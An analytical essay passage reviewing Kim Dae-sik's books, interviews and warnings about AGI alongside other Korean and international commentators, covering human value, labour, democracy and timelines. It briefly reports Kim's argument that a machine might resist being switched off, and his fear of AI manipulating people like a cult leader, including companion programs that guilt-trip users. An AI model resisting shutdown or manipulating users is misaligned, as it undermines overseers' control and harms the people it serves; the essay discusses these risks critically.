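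Part of what Kim foresaw has therefore happened, since people can now put their names to discoveries they can't explain. But the cause differs from the one in the ant comparison. A rule that authors must understand their papers would be pointless if no human could. Aaronson, a computer scientist who blogs about the field, describes one case in which people caught up. OpenAI had released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied it with other specialists, using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and was soon giving whiteboard talks on it. These specialists were among the people in the world best prepared to understand that proof, so the case doesn't show that everyone could follow it, or that specialists will keep up with whatever comes next.

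Under STOC's rule, a reviewer could turn away a correct and important result because nobody can yet explain it well. The committee calls the new policies experiments. Its members evidently think human understanding is worth that risk, now that it no longer comes automatically with a discovery. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into goals that a machine can compute and that don't take people as the standard. A machine with such goals might count a problem as finished once the machine had understood it. Its designers could also require an explanation that a trained person can follow. Laboratories and their funders will make this choice for each system, although Kim presents science without humans as the natural next stage of a long history.

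### Homo Medius and the interviews

From March 2024, Kim and the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon, who uses generative AI in dance works, also interviewed artists, writers and scholars for the newspaper. Their book 사이 인간 ("In-Between Humans") came out on 18 August 2025 with fifteen interviews. At least five of the interviewees had already appeared in the newspaper series. The book also includes three columns by Kim, one of them called "So that humans can still be human".

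Kim explains the title in his prologue. He writes that people today live between the civilisation that *Homo sapiens* built and an unknown one that AI will create, and that this "last generation" needed a name, so the two authors called it Homo Medius, the human in between. The machine translation once mistakenly renders this as "cyber humans", but the Korean word 사이 means "between" and doesn't refer to people with machine parts. Another name on the same page, Homo promptus, for people who depend on typing instructions into a machine, comes from the publisher's description and the title of the chapter with the linguist Shin Ji-young. The publisher also promises "the simplest and most realistic answers", while Kim Hye-yeon writes in the epilogue of keeping the question open.

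Unlike *Homo sapiens*, which means "wise human" and so refers to an ability, Homo Medius describes people only by their place in time. Using the name presupposes that the second civilisation is on its way.

The novelist Jang Kang-myung had objected to that kind of assumption in October 2024. In Kim and Kim's *Jang Kangmyeong's Thoughts on Machines, Humans, and Stories*, Jang complains that people usually ask "What if this happens?" about AI, which treats the future as settled before anyone has discussed what future they want. The interviewers asked how Jang would explain the importance of human frailty to an AI that didn't see the point of it. Jang would ask in return why a machine that asks such questions should exist. Jang thinks people should first choose their goals, such as ending child hunger, and then develop the technology those goals require.

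Jang makes two claims about human frailty. The first is that AI can't tell human stories with real depth, because it has no body, feels no pain and doesn't run out of time. This may be true of some stories, but authors have always written about things they never experienced. Tolstoy described Napoleon's invasion of Russia, which took place sixteen years before he was born, though he had been in other battles. A better machine novelist would refute this claim but not Jang's second, which doesn't depend on what machines can do. It comes from a Haruki Murakami novel in which a character called Rat turns down superhuman powers because he prefers his weakness, with its summer beer and the sound of insects at night. Jang can't say that such a life is better than a machine's, but wants to keep it anyway.

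*The future came first* (Jang, 2025) examines professional Go since AlphaGo. Jang expects many industries to experience what the Go world has since 2016. According to the bookseller's note, some players benefited from AI, while in general players either felt overwhelmed or had to accept its company. Go is a useful test of Kim's question because no human can still hope to be the best player in the world, so people who keep playing need some other reason.

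In January 2025 the philosopher Choi Jin-seok, an emeritus professor at Sogang University in Seoul, told Kim and Kim that dividing people from machines is becoming meaningless as biological and physical barriers fall. Choi argued that both consist of electrons and that engineers could in principle give machines a skin. But the argument about electrons would also erase the line between people and ordinary objects. What people care about in each other, such as whether they can suffer, depends on how their parts work together.

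Even so, Choi Jin-seok has firm advice for people, especially Koreans, who he thinks have grown used to importing knowledge and following other countries. He tells the young to be curious about themselves and to ask who they are and what they want from a short life. This is consistent with dropping the division, because he never says that only humans can be curious. A machine might give someone a good answer to "What do I want?", but the person would still have to decide whether to live by it, much as someone who wants to get stronger has to lift the weights themselves. Kim's case for making art would be more convincing if it rested on the same point.

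In *Is Philosophy Still a Human-Only Domain in the AI Era?*, an interview from April 2024, the curator Lee Dae-hyung doubts that philosophy belongs to humans alone, and so questions the common expectation that creative talent, backed by philosophy, will be humanity's last refuge. Lee repeats a forecast that AI will be a billion times smarter in ten years, which would make people like mosquitoes beside Einstein. No existing scale gives "a billion times smarter" a definite meaning. Lee still expects art to exist in a thousand years, arising from whatever people lack then.

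Other interviewees in the book do name abilities. The architect Yoo Hyun-jun says that AI can propose hundreds or thousands of designs, and that the architect's role becomes picking one, explaining the choice and persuading others. Park Sung-hyun, who runs a company that makes AI chips, stresses the ability to define new problems. Both abilities are worth practising, but machines may eventually acquire them too. Krenn and Champion's programme would give machines goals such as curiosity and novelty, which help scientists find new problems.

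The book also prints an interviewee's answers next to those of a generative AI that had learned about the interviewee, so that readers can compare them. Kim and Kim had tried a similar pairing with the film director Kim Tae-yong in *'Human Kim Taeyong' and 'AI Kim Taeyong' Talk About Movies* in March 2024, as a "Turing test", in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. Readers who know which answer is human will tend to find more depth in it, so a fair test would hide the names and ask about something the interviewee had never discussed in public.

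In the book, the director Kim Tae-yong comments that ChatGPT's answers lack aura, Walter Benjamin's word for what an original has and its copies don't. He thinks aura comes from time. This suggests that comparing the wording of two texts would miss part of the difference between them, since two sentences can be identical even if a person took thirty years to arrive at one and a program produced the other in a second.

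Kim's two columns name no ability that will stay human. In the first he accepts that machines can create, and in the second he imagines them taking over discovery. That scenario also undermines his 2023 rule, "verify and select", because experts could verify very little if they were to AI what ants are to physicists. Kim offers a reason to value what people do that doesn't depend on whether a machine does it better, so better models would not undermine it.

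The interviews continued on similar themes after the book. In *Eating Food Made by Humans in the Age of AI*, from December 2025, Kim and Kim talked with the documentary director Lee Wook-jung about why it matters that a person made the food, and about eating as a way of consuming meaning as well as taste. Someone may well prefer a grandmother's soup to an identical soup from a machine, and that preference can last however good the machines become, provided the eater can find out who made it. But the preference gives the grandmother no say in how anyone uses the machines, and under Kim's idea of coexistence people would have a say as well as dignity.

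## Kim's warnings about AGI, 2025 and 2026

Kim's book about how people might lose their say came out on 18 August 2025, the same day as 사이 인간. Librairie Coréenne's *AGI, Angel or Devil?* includes machine-translated passages from the book, along with a much longer sales text by the publisher. Kim's passages are more tentative than the publisher's text, which predicts a society of "useless people" and recommends "symbiosis" with technology.

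In the first chapter, Kim compares ChatGPT with Mosaic, the 1993 browser that opened the internet to ordinary users. He writes that for fifty years only experts had practical experience of AI, so people imagined no more than self-driving cars and killer robots. He now expects consumers to invent uses that no expert has thought of.

### The golden hour

Kim writes that people may be living in "the last, extremely brief, golden hour" before AGI fully emerges. Doctors call the first hour after a serious injury the golden hour because treatment saves the most lives then. The phrase implies that time is short and that the same action would do less good later.

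One reason for the second point is Kim's earlier argument that a machine might resist being switched off. Another is that a country whose hospitals and tax office run on one company's model can't easily refuse that company's terms. Both reasons apply to steps that are hard to undo. Many mistakes with AI have no such deadline. For example, a bank that finds next year that its lending software is unfair can still replace it.

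Kim also says that any forecast should take into account that technology will keep advancing until the world ends, that society partly repeats itself, and that human nature stays the same. If so, people can use the golden hour to steer the technology but not to stop it, and they will probably compete over AGI as they did over earlier inventions. This is a little too gloomy. Human nature was the same in 1987, when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

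### AI as a cult leader

Kim thinks people worry too much about machines like those in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and too little about AI that gaslights them as a cult leader would, making them doubt their own judgement until they rely on the AI's. This fear suggests that a persuasive enough program could affect the physical world by getting people to act for it, just as a cult leader needs no weapons to get followers to hand over their savings and drop their friends.

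Kim's evidence, though, is about attraction. Citing "British data", he writes that men would date an AI if they could, and that many women would rather date a smart AI than a stupid man. He doesn't identify the survey, so readers can't check how many people answered or what they were asked. The comparison for women also varies both intelligence and whether the partner is human, so the result may show only that people dislike stupid company. To find out whether women prefer machines, a pollster would have to ask them to choose between a smart AI and a smart man.

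Even a sound survey would not establish manipulation, since a person can fall in love with a program that isn't manipulating anyone. Somebody also has to gain from the manipulation, most obviously a company that sells companionship by the month and earns more the longer its customers stay. Such a company would benefit from a companion program that acted hurt whenever its user went out with friends, even if the program had no superintelligence and no wishes of its own. Read this way, the warning applies to ordinary products long before AGI, and a legislator could act on it, for instance by banning companion programs from pleading with customers who are trying to cancel.

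Kim asks whether love between a person and an AI would be true love, and suggests that it may seem fake now but natural later. Love is harder to judge by single acts than the simulated hatred he wrote about in 2024, because people who love someone count on how that person will behave in situations neither has faced yet, such as a long illness. Human partners can leave too, but no third party can rewrite them, while a company could end a program's devotion overnight by changing the model.

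Kim described a milder effect on 14 May 2026 on the KBS2 television programme *Problem Child in House*. An (2026) reports in *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT* that Kim cited an unnamed recent paper that found three years of talking with AI had changed how people talk with one another. More young people reportedly speak to friends as if writing prompts, because people dislike harsh criticism. If so, people can come to prefer agreeable company without anyone deceiving them. But much else changed in those three years, and a researcher would have to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who rarely use them before blaming the technology.

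### What a machine would expect of people

Kim thinks the real question is what behaviour AI will eventually expect from people, and whether it will find them necessary, meaningless or merely amusing. People usually ask what they want AI to become instead. He points out that people take pets home just because they like having them, even though pets don't help them, and asks, "So is that what we want?"

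The pet is better off than the chicken in Kim's 2024 column, but it has no more power. Its owner decides what it eats, whether it breeds and when it is put down. Its life is comfortable for as long as the owner stays fond of it. This isn't coexistence in Kim's sense, because the pet has no say over events and its dignity is doubtful at best.

The comparison also conflicts with Kim's 2024 claim that love would mean nothing to a machine. People keep pets out of affection, so a machine without affection would need some other reason to keep people as pets, such as a goal its designers had given it or a habit of imitation learned from human writing. Designers can influence both of these, so the question is less mysterious than Kim suggests.

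For now, the demands placed on people through software come from other people. When a warehouse program sets the pace for its workers, the employer has chosen the pace. Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor of computing at KAIST, takes this more practical view of AI in general. In *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* ("The Arrival of the AGI Era: Rethinking the Role of University Education", 2026), he calls AI an existing tool and a "lever of intelligence".

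Kim has given one half-joking answer to his own question, which is to speak politely to AI. He once said on YouTube that people should address AI with honorifics, the Korean verb endings and forms of address that show respect. On the May broadcast he called this his biggest mistake on YouTube, because he should have kept the trick to himself. He explained that politeness might improve a person's chances of survival if AI ever takes over the world.

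Courtesy takes almost no effort, but a tiny chance of a benefit justifies even an easy precaution only if the opposite effect is less likely. Nobody knows what such a machine would reward. It might favour people who gave it short, clear instructions, or distrust those who flattered it, and then polite people would do worse.

### Planning for the worst

Kim makes a similar argument seriously in the book's afterword, "How to Navigate the Age of Monsters". He admits that all his worries may be too pessimistic and that AGI may bring a utopia. But he argues that people should prepare for the bad case, because imagining a utopia now and praising AI wouldn't make that utopia any better when it came, whereas "if we face dystopia unprepared, the price will be bitter."

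Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and preparation costs 5 and cuts that loss to 40. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* without preparation and 5 + 40*p* with it. Preparation lowers the expected loss when *p* exceeds 5/60, or about 8 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance it lowers the loss from 20 to 13, while at 5 per cent it raises it from 5 to 7. So on these numbers, someone who thinks things will go well nine times out of ten should still prepare. Kim's argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on disaster being likely.

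The argument assumes that the preparation works. If it has only an even chance of working, it saves 30 on average when disaster comes, and the threshold doubles to about 17 per cent. The argument also doesn't show which preparation to choose, and Kim's expectation that consumers will find uses no expert has imagined makes that choice harder.

Very large losses make the problem worse. Suppose the loss from the disaster were 10,000 and the same preparation cut it to 4,000. Preparing would then be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.08 per cent, and almost any measure would pass as long as somebody claimed it helped. One government could use this calculation to justify halting AGI research, and another could use it to justify building AGI before its rivals do.

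Geoffrey Hinton, whose team produced the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, is more specific. According to *'AI 대부' 제프리 힌턴 "AI, 개발하지 않았더라면 인류에게 더 나았을지도"* (진, 2026), a Korean report from November, he expects an "AI Chernobyl" that year or the next, in which runaway agents and hacking cause blackouts and paralyse finance. He wants an independent licensing system like that of the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States. People can estimate what this would cost and debate whether it would help. These fears need separate preparation, because an examiner might well catch a model that can break into a power grid, but licensing would probably do less about Kim's cult leader. A companion program can win someone over through conversations that each look harmless.

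The other objection is that caution can delay benefits, as when patients wait for a useful drug during its trials. With the original numbers, the threshold rises from 8 to about 21 per cent if preparing also postpones benefits worth 10 when no disaster comes.

Kim Hyeongon, in *AI Megatrends and Future Strategies*, takes nearly the opposite view from Kim Dae-sik. A former president of the National Assembly Futures Institute, he welcomes humanlike AI as "new family, colleagues, coaches" and expects the benefits to grow as people embrace it. He is careless about the risks Kim Dae-sik describes, since a person who accepts a machine as family is easier to manipulate. But he is right that good outcomes take work too. A country that wants AI to find new drugs has to pay for trials and decide who may use patients' records. Imagining a utopia could help people see what they would have to do to reach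 it, which Kim Dae-sik's argument leaves out.

### Work, income and the vote

Kim's views on income and democracy are harder to establish. An anonymous investment blog, korea-to-you's *AGI*, summarises an argument about them under the title of the 2025 book, but cites *Kim Dae-sik's Human vs. Machine*, the title of Kim's 2016 book. A 2016 book can't have discussed ChatGPT, so the blogger was probably summarising a later talk or programme with the same name. The summary may mix Kim's ideas with the blogger's, and the advice to buy index funds, which has its own heading, is most likely the blogger's.

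According to the blog, AGI would take away people's chance to earn money by working. Young people would suffer first because they have no experience to prove they are better than AI. Governments might replace lost wages with a basic income or "basic stock", meaning shares in a company such as OpenAI.

Shares would give people part of the profits from the machines that replaced them, but at an assumed dividend of 3 per cent, a person would need stock worth 400 million won to receive a million won a month. A fall in one company's profits would also cut everybody's income at once. According to the blog, countries should also refuse free AGI services, since the provider could raise the price once they depended on them. The advice to build up capital quickly is least useful to people with no wages to save, who are the blog's main concern.

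Whether wages would disappear depends on what one means by AGI. An expert column from UNIST, *AI와 노동의 미래, 데이터는 무엇을 말하는가* ("AI and the Future of Labour: What Do the Data Say?"), expects a great reallocation of tasks rather than the end of labour. It cites the weavers who broke machines in Nottingham in 1811. The machines did push out craftsmen, but the factories then employed people on a new scale. The columnist admits that this time is somewhat different, because AI is aimed at the mental work of office professionals rather than the manual work of factory workers.

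The difference may be larger than that. Displaced weavers could move to work that the looms couldn't do, but a machine that can do all intellectual work more cheaply than people can do the new office jobs as well as the old ones. The columnist's history is therefore a good guide to AI that falls short of AGI, while the blog's argument depends on AGI itself. Some jobs could be lost without AGI. Kim Jin-hyung's example is COIN, a special-purpose system that JP Morgan introduced in 2017 to process loan contracts. It replaced 360,000 hours of expert work, about what 180 people do in a year. The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs already counts the disappearance of labour among a "third generation" of social risks.

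The blog compares all this with ancient Rome. In its account, slaves took the citizens' work, and the citizens lived unhappily on a kind of basic income and took pleasure in watching others die in the Colosseum. This is thin history, because many free Romans went on working and the state's grain handouts were not a full income. Idleness did not cost Romans their votes either. The emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates to the Senate in AD 14, more than sixty years before the Colosseum opened.

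The claim about democracy is that "one person, one vote" rests on people's contribution through labour, and so would lose its legitimacy if that labour became worthless. But modern democracies don't make the vote depend on labour, since pensioners and the unemployed can vote too. When the futurist Clem Bezold came to Korea to receive a KAIST award, he proposed a partial remedy, which was to make "meaningful contribution" the goal for a society facing unemployment from AI (The Asia Business Daily, *Clem Bezold, Founder of IAF, Stresses Redesigning Society Around "Meaningful Contribution"*). This could give recognition to people who do unpaid care, but it wouldn't be a safe basis for the vote, because someone too ill to contribute needs political protection more than most.

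A more convincing argument about power is that employers and politicians have reasons to listen to workers, apart from any right workers have, because workers can strike and governments need their taxes. The Asia Business Daily's *Physical AI* describes strong opposition by Hyundai Motor's union to a two-legged robot called Atlas. The union has leverage because Hyundai still needs its members to build cars. If robots could build the cars alone, the members could still vote, but a strike would no longer threaten Hyundai, and a few owners of AGI would find it easier to get their way. The blog calls the result technological feudalism.

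### Using the brain less

Kim told the KBS2 audience that people will use their brains less in a future dominated by AI. He joked that in thirty years they may have to pay to learn Excel as brain exercise, as office workers now pay to lift weights in a gym. The comparison raises a concern about inequality, since the people who most need exercise aren't always the ones who pay for it.

유 (2026), in *5~20년 뒤 '집단적 치매'에 빠질 수도"…유발 하라리와 MS 술레이만이 본 초지능*, reports a related warning from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari that humanity could fall into "collective dementia" within 5 to 20 years, no longer understanding the systems it lives with. Harari proposes spending one dollar on human consciousness for every ten spent on AI. Kim's spreadsheet lessons might keep one person's mind in shape, but they wouldn't prevent this collective loss of understanding. A country full of skilled spreadsheet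 users could still have nobody who understood how its banks' AI sets interest rates.

Kim's university, KAIST, has a plan that deals with both problems. In August 2026 its president, Bae Choong-sik, announced a three-stage curriculum, according to *'Beyond Now' 외친 배충식 KAIST 총장 "AI에 지배당해선 안 돼"* (정, 2026). Students first learn to think without AI, then to use it, and finally to design and direct it. Bae wants students of basic science and the humanities to write, debate and present at some distance from AI before they rely on it. Graduates who have never worked through a problem unaided would be poorly prepared to do the expert checking that Kim recommended in 2023. KAIST could find out whether the plan works by testing its graduates without AI a few years later.

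### Autonomy in three to five years

Kim's dates don't form a single timetable. In April 2023 he suggested that generative AI might already be turning into AGI. The blog gives 2 to 5 years or 20 to 30 years, which are probably the views of two camps. On television in May 2026, Kim predicted that AI may have autonomy in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031.

Others disagree just as widely about when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Seoul in April 2026 that the AGI era was within five years, according to Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026). In September the lawmaker Im Moon-young said that AGI "has now become a reality", as Financial News' *I Hope Korea Becomes a Country That Uses and Builds AI Well* (2026) reports. If Im is right, Kim's golden hour is nearly over. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can look at the same system and differ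 by five years on when AGI arrives.

Autonomy is just as ambiguous. It can mean acting for long periods without instructions, and in that sense Kim's forecast was already out of date. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Kim probably meant having something like a will of one's own, since that was the subject of the conversation. He made the prediction after the entertainer Hong Jin-kyung described getting annoyed with ChatGPT, which then seemed to respond with emotion.

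Progress in ability is poor evidence that an AI system will set its own goals. According to a Jeonbuk National University laboratory's summary of a 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI's planning horizon had been doubling every seven months, and lately every four. Over five years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 380 hours (more than nine working weeks) at the slower rate and about 33,000 hours (about sixteen working years) at the faster one. However long the task, a person could still have given the system its goal.

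Planning many steps ahead towards somebody else's goal is also an old idea. Kim Kee-eung, who heads a national AI research centre in Korea, begins a November 2026 column on agents with Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who named dynamic programming in the early 1950s. The method finds the best series of decisions by working backwards from later choices to earlier ones, but a person has to specify what counts as best.

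Bengio also separates the two. He argues that an AI needs both the intention and the capability to do harm, and he focuses on intention because he thinks developers can't easily hold back capability. In Kim's terms, working on intention would give preparation for the golden hour a specific target. To tell whether that work was succeeding, or whether Kim's forecast had come true, researchers would have to look at more than how long an agent can work. They could let an agent finish its task, give it no further instructions, and see whether it started pursuing a goal that neither its user nor its training had given it.
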